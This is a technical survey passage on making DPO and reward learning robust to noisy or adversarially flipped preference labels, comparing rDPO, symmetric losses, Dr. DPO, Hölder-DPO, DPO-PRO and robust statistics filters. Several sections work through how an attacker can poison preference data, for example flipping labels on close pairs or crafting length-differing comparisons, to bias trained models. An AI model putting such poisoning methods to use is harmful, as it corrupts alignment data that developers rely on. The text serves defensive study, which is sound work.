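### The rDPO guarantee

For log-linear policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that with high probability the suboptimality gap is at most of order

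$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\beta\,(1-2\eta)}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how poorly the reference policy's responses cover the feature space, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins that the policy class allows. The factor $1/(1-2\eta)$ comes from comparing noise with curvature. Before the division by $1-2\eta$, each label contributes a random term of bounded size to the gradient, with mean zero at the true parameters. The curvature of the loss, however, is only $1-2\eta$ times that of DPO. Weaker curvature lets the same noise push the estimate further from the truth.

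The theorem assumes that the learner knows $\eta$, that flips are independent of everything else, that clean preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the optimal policy is log-linear. The comparisons must also cover every direction in feature space; otherwise, an extra term appears that shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. The paper also has a version for neural networks, but its bound on the parameter error contains a term that does not shrink with more data.

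The constants are large. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $1/(\gamma\beta)$ is about 570 for scores $\theta^\top\psi$ of size up to 10, and about 1.6 million for scores up to 30. The bound is therefore useful for understanding how the error scales with $\eta$ and $n$, but gives little information about the error on a particular dataset.

To reach the same bound as DPO on clean labels, rDPO needs $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is about 2.8 times as many at $\eta = 0.2$ and 25 times at $\eta = 0.4$. The actual factor can be higher, since this is a ratio of two upper bounds. The last two columns below give the exact large-sample ratio for estimating the gap of a single pair from repeated labels.

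| Flip rate | Extra data implied by the bound | True gap of 1 | True gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8× | 3.3× | 10.8× |
| 0.4 | 25× | 32× | 134× |

Flips cost more on clear-cut pairs because they bury the few dissenting labels that reveal the size of the gap.

### Experiments with rDPO

In the film-review experiment, reversing 40% of the labels lowered the mean reward of ordinary DPO from 0.99 to 0.88. Chowdhury and colleagues report that rDPO stayed at 0.99, while conservative DPO fell to 0.83, lower than uncorrected DPO. Two other uncorrected pairwise losses, IPO (squared loss) and SLiC (hinge loss), reached 0.82 and 0.90.

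They ran the same comparison for RLHF, training a reward model on the noisy labels and then the policy by reinforcement learning. The mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary reward loss, 0.87 with the conservative one and 0.94 with the corrected one. The conservative loss helped here even though its smoothing shrinks reward gaps, as it does in DPO, so the bias of a loss is not enough to predict how well the policy will do. This task also does not penalise overconfidence, since rewards seem to top out near 1 and a policy that exaggerated every gap in favour of positive reviews would lose no reward.

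For real conversations they used Anthropic's helpful–harmless dataset, whose true flip rate is unknown. They tried $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. Accuracy depends only on the signs of the margins, so it is weak evidence about which $\eta$ gets their sizes right. Language models then judged the trained policies' answers against the dataset's preferred responses. These are the improvements in win rate over the starting model.

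| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The ranking is the same for both models. The paper calls rDPO's lead significant, but the table has no error bars, and the lead for the smaller model is two points.

### Symmetric losses

Another way to handle random flips needs no value of $\eta$. A loss is symmetric if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ equals a constant $K$ for every margin. Averaging such a loss over random flips gives

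$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(z) + \eta\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\eta)\,\ell(z) + \eta K.$$

If a loss satisfies $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)=K$ for some constant $K$, random flips only rescale the expected loss and shift it by a constant, so they do not move its minimum for any flip rate $\eta$ below one half. The logistic loss of DPO fails this condition, because $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is 1.6 at a margin of 1 and 3.1 at a margin of 3. The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^z)$ satisfies it with $K = 1$. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use symmetric losses in DPO and call the method SymPO.

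Under the sigmoid loss, a label that contradicts the policy by a margin of 3 has a gradient weight of 0.045, the same as a label that agrees by 3. The weight is 0.25 when the policy is undecided. A flipped label therefore does little harm if the policy already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, but correct labels are also slow to change a policy that is confidently wrong.

The method cannot recover the size of reward gaps, because the average sigmoid loss keeps falling as A's margin over B grows, whether annotators prefer A 55% or 95% of the time. Nishimori and colleagues prove only that the minimizer ranks responses correctly, and that a correct ranking is enough for the trained policy to have a higher true reward than the reference policy. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between all possible pairs and a reward function that can take any form, and it gives no lower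 bound on the improvement.

Uncorrected DPO has the same guarantee under these assumptions, because random flips at a rate below one half never change which response wins a majority, and the ranking theorem also covers the logistic loss. Any advantage of symmetric losses must therefore appear with limited data or limited models, where the ranking theorem no longer applies but flips still don't move the minimum of the sigmoid loss.

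Like Liang and colleagues, Nishimori and colleagues argue that class-dependent error rates reduce to a single rate, and their argument also requires the order of the responses to be arbitrary. Their motivating example, an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers whatever their quality, may not meet that condition. Suppose GPT-4's answer is always listed first and deserves to win 30% of the time, and the annotator reverses 40% of the labels that go against it. It then wins $0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 58\%$ of the recorded comparisons, and a model trained with a symmetric loss ranks it above the other answer.

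Their first experiment used 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit as the better response. After 100 passes over data with 40% of the labels flipped, the model trained with the logistic loss ranked 58% of test pairs correctly, and the one trained with the sigmoid loss ranked 69% correctly. Symmetry alone is not enough for good performance. The unhinged loss $1 - z$ is also symmetric, but it reached only 78% on clean labels, compared with 90% for the logistic loss.

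They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons each from the helpful–harmless dataset (HH) and UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by a language model. They gave rDPO the true rate of injected flips. GPT-4o-mini judged the trained models' responses against reference responses, and the table shows win rates in percent.

| Loss | HH, no added flips | HH, η = 0.4 | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, η = 0.4 |
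|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

rDPO did no better than DPO here, even though it was designed for this setting, where flips are random and their rate is known. The sigmoid loss did better, but more than half of its lead on each dataset existed without added flips. That part of the lead may still come from robustness, since the datasets already contained label errors, or the loss may simply suit this kind of training.

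### Flip rates that depend on the comparison

With a separate flip rate $\eta_i$ for each comparison, a single correction no longer fits all of them. Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), the method of Xu and colleagues, builds the flips into the predicted probability of the recorded label:

$$-\log\big((1-\eta_i)\,\sigma(z) + \eta_i\,\sigma(-z)\big).$$

For a constant flip rate, this is a loss that Chowdhury and colleagues considered and rejected as biased, because its average over flips differs from the clean DPO loss. But that average is still smallest at the true gap, where the predicted rate of recorded labels equals the actual rate. The loss is also bounded, lying between 0.22 and 1.61 at $\eta_i = 0.2$, so no single label can dominate training. Unlike rDPO's loss for log-linear policies, however, it is not convex, so there is no guarantee that training will avoid getting stuck in a poor local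 minimum.

Xu and colleagues prove that the FA-DPO loss on flipped data has the same minimizer as the DPO loss on clean data, provided that the flip rates are correct and none equals one half. In practice the method has to learn those rates, so it alternates between updating the flip model and updating the policy. Another theorem shows that the flip model converges quickly, but it assumes that the policy already predicts the true preference probabilities. Each theorem assumes that one of the two models is already correct, so neither shows that training both together from a poor start would make them correct.

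In the experiments, a logistic model of features such as response length assigned each pair a flip probability, and the experimenters reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. At a total flip ratio of 40% on UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B ranked 71% of clean test pairs correctly when trained with FA-DPO, against 52% with DPO and 48% with rDPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracies were 79%, 65% and 64%. These differences are large, but FA-DPO's own flip model was also logistic and used length features, so its form suited the simulated errors. The win rates seem noisy, since DPO's win rate with Pythia-1B rose from 56% at 20% flips to 64% at 40%. With no added flips, FA-DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback was 66.9% and DPO's was 67.0%.

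### Why ordinary DPO often tolerates random flips

In the experiments of Nishimori and colleagues, rDPO may have performed weakly against plain DPO because developers train on preferences only briefly. At the start, every margin is zero and every comparison has the same weight, which at $\eta = 0.2$ is 0.50 under DPO, 0.30 under conservative DPO and 0.83 under rDPO. The three methods therefore begin by moving in the same direction and differ only in step size. Their directions diverge once the margins have grown.

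Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse this early phase for DPO, IPO and SLiC without any correction. In their model, each prompt's feature vector belongs to one of two clusters on a sphere, with opposite preferences between two one-token responses. A flipped label pushes the decision boundary in the opposite direction to a correct one. With equal weights, the total push is therefore about $1-2\eta$ times what clean labels would give, plus sampling noise, and it still points the right way.

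Their theorem bounds the share of new comparisons that the model ranks wrongly after a limited number of gradient steps. Let $c$ measure how tightly the clusters are concentrated and let $d$ be the number of features. If the clusters are far enough apart and

$$\eta \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+c}{c}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}\right),$$

the error is at most a constant times $\exp\!\big(-d c^2/(5(2+c))\big)$. The flip rate does not appear in this bound at all, only in the condition. With $d = 4096$, as in Llama models, the exponential factor is about 0.02 at $c = 0.1$ and negligible at $c = 0.5$. When concentration is low, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as $1/\big(c^2(1-2\eta)^2\big)$, which has the same dependence on $\eta$ as the rDPO bound.

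Im and Li tested the prediction by fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's sets of statements about AI behaviour. For statements about willingness to make acausal trades, the mean features of the two classes were 18.3 apart, and accuracy held up to fairly high flip rates. For statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, the distance was 5.1, and accuracy began to fall at lower flip rates. However, the theorem concerns rankings of two fixed answers, whereas a policy that writes whole responses also depends on the sizes of the gaps.

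They add that if flip rates vary between comparisons, their result should hold with the average rate. This is safe to assume only when the rates are unrelated to content. Xu and colleagues ran experiments in which flips depended on features, and DPO with Pythia-1B performed close to chance when 40% of the labels were flipped.

### When someone chooses the flips

The proof that rDPO is unbiased averages over random flips whose probability does not depend on the comparison. If an attacker chooses which labels to reverse, this assumption fails and the correction enlarges the error the attack causes. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs that differ only in length, 200 chosen flips produced a split of 700 to 300 and a false gap of 0.85 in favour of the longer response. With $\eta = 0.2$, rDPO treats the 300 labels for the shorter response as inflated by random flips. It infers that the longer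 response would win a fraction $(0.7 - 0.2)/0.6 \approx 0.83$ of clean labels, which gives a gap of 1.61, nearly twice the uncorrected error. If the attacker reverses 300 labels and the learner sets $\eta$ to 0.3, the implied fraction is an impossible 1.25, and the rDPO loss has no minimum.

A symmetric loss does no better, because it follows the majority and ranks the longer response first. FA-DPO cannot describe the attack either. Its flip rate may depend on how much the two lengths differ, but not on which response is longer. When annotators are truly indifferent, such flips leave the split at 500 to 500 whatever the flip rate, so its model can fit a 700 to 300 split only as a real preference for length.

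## Distributionally robust and outlier-discounting versions of DPO

Corrections for random flips need an assumption about how labels go wrong. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) assumes instead that the distribution the learner should train on, $Q$, lies within a distance $\rho$ of the observed data $P$. The learner then trains for the least favourable $Q$ in that neighbourhood:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)].$$

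As before, $z$ is the margin of a comparison and $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ is its DPO loss. This worst-case objective protects against a change in who judges the responses, but it can do harm when labels are wrong. Some methods called "distributionally robust" do the reverse of what the formula describes.

### The reweighting and its sign

Suppose the distance is the KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$. Then $Q$ can only give the $n$ observed comparisons new weights $q_i$ that sum to 1. Let $\tau > 0$ be the multiplier for the distance constraint and $\lambda$ the multiplier for the sum. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

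$$\ell_i - \tau\big(\log(nq_i)+1\big) - \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)}.$$

The weight of a comparison grows exponentially with its loss. When the neighbourhood is small, $\tau$ is large and the weights are nearly equal. Apart from a constant, the learner minimizes $\tau\log\big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\big)$, a smoothed version of the largest loss in the dataset.

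If the learner instead trains on the most favourable $Q$ in the neighbourhood, the exponent changes sign and the weights become proportional to $\exp(-\ell_i/\tau)$. The objective becomes a soft minimum, $-\tau\log\big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\tau}\big)$. Here is each comparison's share of the total gradient weight under both weightings, for a batch of four comparisons at $\tau = 1$.

| Margin | Loss | Weight, worst case | Weight, soft minimum | Gradient share, DPO | Gradient share, worst case | Gradient share, soft minimum |
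|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 4% | 43% | 3% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 5% | 33% | 15% | 2% | 37% |
| 0 | 0.69 | 8% | 22% | 28% | 5% | 47% |
| −3 | 3.05 | 83% | 2% | 54% | 93% | 8% |

If the last label is flipped, 93% of the update under the worst-case objective goes to fitting a wrong label. The soft minimum gives that label almost no weight, which is a problem if the label is correct and is the only evidence about a type of user under-represented in the dataset.

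The fitted reward gaps show the same conflict. Suppose a pair has many labels and a fraction $p$ of them favour response A. Balancing the updates from the two kinds of label gives a gap of $\frac{\tau}{\tau+1}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ under the worst case and, provided $\tau > 1$, $\frac{\tau}{\tau-1}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ under the soft minimum. If 90% of the labels favour A, ordinary DPO fits a 90% probability that A is preferred. The worst-case objective at $\tau = 1$ fits 75%, and the soft minimum at $\tau = 2$ fits 98.8%. The labels don't show whether the other 10% are mistakes or a minority taste, so choosing the sign means assuming one or the other.

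### Worst-case methods: KLDPO and WDPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops two worst-case methods. One, Kullback–Leibler DPO (KLDPO), weights each comparison by $\exp((\ell_i - \bar\ell)/\tau)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss. Normalizing the weights cancels the mean and leaves the worst-case formula above. A 2026 survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, also notes that the inner distribution of robust DPO concentrates on high-loss examples, and it lists systematically wrong labels among the method's limitations.

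Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) measures the distance between two distributions by how far the data must move to turn one into the other. The worst case can therefore include comparisons that resemble the observed ones but are not in the dataset. The practical version of WDPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss, proportional to the root-mean-square size of the loss gradient with respect to the input data. For a log-linear policy with the feature difference as input, that gradient has size $\beta\|\theta\|\sigma(-z)$. The penalty therefore discourages large parameters. High-loss comparisons contribute most to it, and it does not discount flipped labels.

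For log-linear policies, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues prove that the parameter error of both methods shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ in the number of comparisons $n$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound takes sixteen times as many comparisons instead of four, though they leave open whether a better analysis would close this gap. The error is the distance to the parameters that are optimal for the worst case among distributions near the data distribution. If the data distribution contains flipped labels, the theorem only guarantees convergence to parameters that those flips have already shifted.

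Their experiments test changes in preference, not label errors. In one, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear and evaluated it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO's performance fell as the evaluation preferences moved away from the training preferences, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable. In another, a reward model scored ten responses to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. With Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from DPO's 0.62 to as much as 0.75, but its score on MUSR, a reasoning test, fell from 0.44 to 0.36 or lower. The experiments used $\tau$ between 0.005 and 0.1. At 0.1, the last comparison in the table above would get almost all the weight, so these settings look risky for data with flipped labels.

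In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) consider worst-case rewards instead of worst-case data. They lower each response's estimated reward by an uncertainty term, computed from a graph of which responses annotators compared, so responses with few comparisons lose the most. In a small gridworld, the method raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, a simplified version left preference accuracy at 0.58, with a confidence interval from about 0.48 to 0.67. Neither test added flipped labels, so the results are evidence about sparse comparisons more than about corrupted labels.

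### Dr. DPO is a soft minimum

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, present Distributionally Robustifying DPO, or Dr. DPO, as optimization against the worst case. Its loss is

$$-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(h/\beta')\big], \qquad h = \log\sigma(z) = -\ell(z).$$

This is the soft minimum, with $\beta'$ replacing $\tau$. Like DRO, the derivation starts by maximizing over distributions near the data, but it maximizes the log-likelihood $h$, so it selects the distribution with the lowest loss. In the paper's example, an unflipped comparison has $h = -0.1$ and a flipped one has $h = -1.0$. At $\beta' = 0.1$ their weights are about 2 and 0, so the flipped label has almost no influence. A true worst-case distribution would give it nearly all the weight.

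The sign also affects the paper's guarantee. The paper takes $Q$ to be an ideal distribution with correct rankings and claims that the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss on $Q$. However, the proof gives an upper bound on the average of $h$, which is the negative of the loss, so it gives a lower bound on the loss. A low Dr. DPO loss therefore does not guarantee a low loss on correctly labelled data.

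The theory of symmetric losses gives the method a better justification. At the default $\beta' = 1$, the objective is the negative logarithm of the average of $\sigma(z)$. Minimizing it over the whole dataset is the same as minimizing the average sigmoid loss $1-\sigma(z)$, and random flips do not move the minimum of that loss. Small batches change this slightly, because the logarithm applies to each batch separately. The objective also shares the sigmoid loss's drawback that the fitted gaps have no finite size. At $\beta' = 2$ the gaps are finite but twice those of DPO. With 20% random flips, true gaps of 1 and 3 are fitted as 1.1 and 2.4, which is closer than DPO's 0.57 and 1.2. On clean labels, however, they would be fitted as 2 and 6.

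Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the helpful–harmless data and reversed up to 40% of the labels at random. Accuracy below is the percentage of test comparisons where the model's ranking matched the dataset's. Win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen response.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
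|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO's accuracy was 2.6 points higher than DPO's without added flips and 3.6 points higher with 40% added, so most of its lead did not depend on the injected errors. Wu and colleagues attribute the 2.6-point lead to errors already in the dataset. The win rates are harder to interpret because Dr. DPO's rose by five points when the labels got much worse. Robustness could explain an unchanged win rate but not a higher one, so some of the differences in win rate are probably noise or a quirk of the judge.

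### Hölder-DPO and the redescending property

In robust statistics, the influence function measures how fast the fitted parameters change when a very small share of contamination is added to the data. An estimator is redescending if a data point's influence falls back to zero as the point becomes more extreme. A preference label is extreme when it contradicts a ranking to which the clean model assigns very high probability, so the label's margin $z$ is large and negative.

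DPO lacks this property. Its gradient weight $\sigma(-z)$ approaches 1 for such labels, while conservative DPO's approaches $1-\eta$ and rDPO's approaches $(1-\eta)/(1-2\eta)$. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, replace the DPO loss with one derived from a robust divergence, and call the method Hölder-DPO:

$$-(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(z)^\gamma + \gamma\,\sigma(z)^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

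Its gradient has a weight proportional to $\sigma(z)^\gamma\,\sigma(-z)^2$. At the default $\gamma = 2$, this weight is largest at a margin of 0 and falls to 62% of that maximum at $-1$, 3% at $-3$, and below 0.1% at $-5$. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that the influence of a flipped label goes to zero in the limit if the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities are bounded and change smoothly.

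They also claim that no earlier variant of DPO, including Dr. DPO, has this property. But the gradient that Wu's group derived for Dr. DPO has a weight proportional to $\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}\sigma(-z)$, which goes to zero in the same limit. The qualitative difference between the two methods therefore seems smaller than the paper suggests.

An influence function describes infinitesimal contamination, so the theorem alone implies little about a dataset with 40% of its labels wrong. For random flips, there is a stronger argument at $\gamma = 2$. The Hölder loss is then $2\sigma(z)^3 - 3\sigma(z)^2$, and its values at $z$ and $-z$ always add up to $-1$, so it is a symmetric loss. It therefore has the same protection against random flips as the sigmoid loss, and like that loss it cannot recover the size of a gap. An attacker can also avoid the discount by flipping labels on close pairs, where the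 weight is highest.

Hölder-DPO also estimates the contaminated share $\varepsilon$. If flipped labels have no influence, the objective depends only on the clean comparisons, which make up a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model's probabilities by an extra factor $\xi$ and derive a formula for the best $\xi$, which should be close to $1-\varepsilon$. They then mark the least likely comparisons, up to the estimated share, as mislabelled. A developer can remove these suspect pairs before training.

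The estimate assumes that the true model gives flipped labels almost no probability. This holds for pairs with a large reward gap. But when the gap is 1, a flipped label favoring the worse response still has probability 0.27 and can't be distinguished from an uncorrupted label favoring that response. In the film-review task with 40% of labels flipped, the estimate also depended heavily on $\gamma$.

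| γ | Mean reward | Estimated share of flips | Marked labels that were flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 24% | 93% |
| 6 | 0.96 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.95 | 44% | 79% |

Setting $\gamma = 6$ gives nearly the right share, but choosing that value requires already knowing the share. Detection was almost perfect on a cleaned version of the helpful–harmless data, but GPT-4 had written the preferred responses, so the two responses in each pair probably differed in quality more than usual. On multilingual conversations with 40% flips, a 12-billion-parameter model had a GPT-4 win rate of 65% with Hölder-DPO, 62% with Dr. DPO and 60% with both DPO and rDPO.

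### DPO-PRO: a worst case over the label

A worst-case objective need not reweight whole comparisons. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the prompts and responses fixed and let only the preference probability vary. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from a soft label $q$, the estimated probability that the first response wins, which might come from several annotators or from a reward model. The adversary may replace $q$ with any $p$ that satisfies $(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q)$. It moves $q$ against the policy's current ranking, which turns the loss into

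$$\text{DPO loss} + c\,|z|, \qquad c = \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

with $c$ capped where $p$ would leave the range from 0 to 1. DPO-PRO is therefore on the worst-case side, but it cannot concentrate training on a few high-loss comparisons. Its effect is to shrink margins, most strongly where the soft label is uncertain. At $\rho = 0.1$, a pair with $q = 0.73$ has a fitted gap of 0.37 instead of 1, and any pair with $q$ between 0.35 and 0.65 has a gap of zero. If every comparison has a single yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1, the penalty vanishes, and DPO-PRO is ordinary DPO.

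*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) also restricts the worst case to labels, but its labels are rankings of several responses. It finds the method most useful when errors affect the top of the ranking. *TPO* (2026) applies a worst case to the labels, the prompts and the weights of different groups of data. Its label term penalizes only positive margins, which keeps them from growing without bound, much as conservative DPO does.

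Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. They took a reward model's preference probabilities as the true ones and mixed them with the reversed probabilities at rates $\eta$ of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The table gives win rates in percent against the dataset's chosen responses, first as scored by the reward model and then as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

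| Method | Reward model, η = 0 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.6 | Judge, η = 0 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

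The paper states that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but DPO and Dr. DPO both scored higher at noise level 0.3. Without noise, DPO-PRO scored highest on the reward model's measure and slightly below plain DPO on the judge's. Its clearest advantage is at 0.6, where the recorded preferences favour the worse response on average. All the soft labels then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so at $\rho = 0.1$ the loss is lowest if the policy never moves from the reference. Staying at the reference is sensible when the labels are mostly reversed, but it does not recover the true preferences.

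The second task was to write reward functions for a maternal health programme that allocates phone calls to mothers. A language model compared candidate functions ten times each to produce soft labels, and Llama 3 8B was trained on them. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% of the judge's comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. At a flip rate of 0.3 the order reversed: DPO won 45.0%, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. Dr. DPO and DPO-PRO did much better with noisier labels, which again suggests that the win rates are unstable.

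It is also unclear which method the Dr. DPO rows represent. In their appendix, Kim and colleagues write its loss as $\beta'\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(\ell/\beta')]$, with the opposite sign to the original. If their code follows that formula, the baseline was the KL worst-case loss, which raises the weight of flipped labels, whereas Dr. DPO lowers it.

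## Estimating a reward from adversarially corrupted comparisons

Losses that discount outliers give little weight to labels that contradict the model's predictions, but an attacker can choose comparisons that the model learns to fit. Robust statistics offers guarantees against such an attacker when the reward is linear in fixed features, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\psi(x,y)$, so that learning it is logistic regression on the feature differences $v$. The guarantees bound the distance between an estimate $\hat\theta$ and the true $\theta^*$ when an adversary controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, though some error remains however large the dataset is.

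Each comparison contributes $\sigma(-\theta^\top v)\,v$ to the gradient of the log-likelihood, and maximum likelihood chooses the $\theta$ where the average contribution is zero. With many clean comparisons, this $\theta$ is close to $\theta^*$. An adversary who shifts the average shifts the estimate, so the basic problem is to estimate the mean of a set of vectors when some of them are corrupted.

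### Why dimension matters

Suppose the clean vectors come from a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1 in every direction. In one dimension, the median has an error of order $\varepsilon$. In $d$ dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate can produce an error of that order in every coordinate, for a total error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. With 384 features and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about 0.98, ignoring constants. The filtering method that Diakonikolas and Kane describe has an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ in any dimension, which is about 0.09 here.

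Discarding the points farthest from the centre does not solve the problem, because corrupted points can shift the average without being unusually far out. Small deviations in 384 coordinates add up, so a typical clean point lies about $\sqrt{384}\approx 19.6$ from the mean. An attacker can place 5% of the points at this distance, all in the same direction, and move the average by $0.05\times 19.6 = 0.98$.

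The Tukey median, which combines the medians along all possible directions, is more accurate. Its error is of order $\varepsilon$ for Gaussian data, but computing it exactly is NP-hard.

### The spectral filter

The attacker's points have ordinary lengths, but they all lie in one direction. Along that direction the clean points have a standard deviation of 1 and the corrupted ones lie 19.6 away, so the variance is about 19 instead of 1. Any large shift in the average also raises the variance in some direction. To move the average by $\Delta$, a share $\varepsilon$ of the points must lie $\Delta/\varepsilon$ from the true mean on average in that direction, which adds at least $\varepsilon(\Delta/\varepsilon)^2 = \Delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance.

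The spectral filter searches for this extra variance:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction of greatest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project the points onto that direction and find a cutoff beyond which there are several times more points than clean Gaussian data would have. Remove the points beyond it and go back to step 1.

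Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with a suitable cutoff, more than two thirds of the points removed in each round are corrupted. They also prove that if the filter stops when the greatest remaining variance is $1+\lambda$, the error of the mean is at most of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}+\sqrt{\varepsilon\lambda}$. The filter does not have to find every corrupted point. Those scattered in random directions may look exactly like clean ones, but their effects on the mean largely cancel.

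The logarithm in the error comes from the tails of the clean data. An adversary can delete the most extreme 5% of clean points along a direction, which changes the variance by an amount of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)\approx 0.15$. The filter must tolerate changes of this size, so it can miss a shift of $\Delta$ in the mean if the variance this adds, about $\Delta^2/\varepsilon$, is no larger. Setting $\Delta^2/\varepsilon = \varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ gives $\Delta = \varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$.

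### Trimmed maximum likelihood

For the regression itself, Mandal and colleagues use trimmed maximum likelihood, which fits the model to the share $1-\varepsilon$ of the comparisons that it explains best:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta\;\max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)n}\;\sum_{i\in S}\log\sigma(\theta^\top v_i).$$

Trying every subset $S$ is infeasible, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the comparisons with the highest likelihood under the current $\theta$ and refitting $\theta$ to them by logistic regression. A comparison dropped in one round can return in the next. The algorithm stops when a round improves the log-likelihood by less than $\varepsilon^2$. It may not reach the global maximum, but the proof covers any point where it stops.

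Trimming can remove honest minority labels, because they too are unlikely under the model. For example, a learner might trim 5% of 1,000 labels for one pair with a true reward gap of 1.

| Attack | Labels for and against the better response | Gap, ordinary fit | Gap, trimmed fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 731 to 269 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 50 labels flipped against it | 681 to 319 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 50 labels flipped in its favour | 781 to 219 | 1.27 | 1.53 |

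Trimming removes 50 minority labels in every case. This undoes most of an attack that contradicts the majority, but it nearly doubles the error from an attack that exaggerates the majority's preference.

Both effects are stronger when one response is clearly better. With a true gap of 3, only 47 labels in 1,000 favour the worse response. If an attacker flips 50 more labels against the better response, the ordinary fit lowers the estimated gap to 2.23, and trimming brings it back to 2.96. Without an attack, trimming deletes all 47 labels that favour the worse response, and the fitted gap is then infinite unless the size of $\theta$ is limited.

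### When the attacker also changes the responses

Mandal and colleagues note that the alternating algorithm works on its own only if the corruption is limited to the labels. An attacker who also writes the responses can create comparisons with far more influence, as in the earlier example about length.

In that example, 9,900 clean comparisons had length differences of 0.05, and the attacker supplied another 100 with a difference of 1. If annotators do not care about length and the attacker labels all 100 in favour of the longer response, the true weight on length is zero, but ordinary logistic regression gives about 2.0. At that weight, the corrupted labels have a likelihood of 0.88, while the clean ones have a likelihood of about 0.52 if the longer response won and 0.48 if the shorter one did. Trimming the least likely 1% of the data therefore removes only clean comparisons in which the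 shorter response won, and refitting raises the weight to about 2.1.

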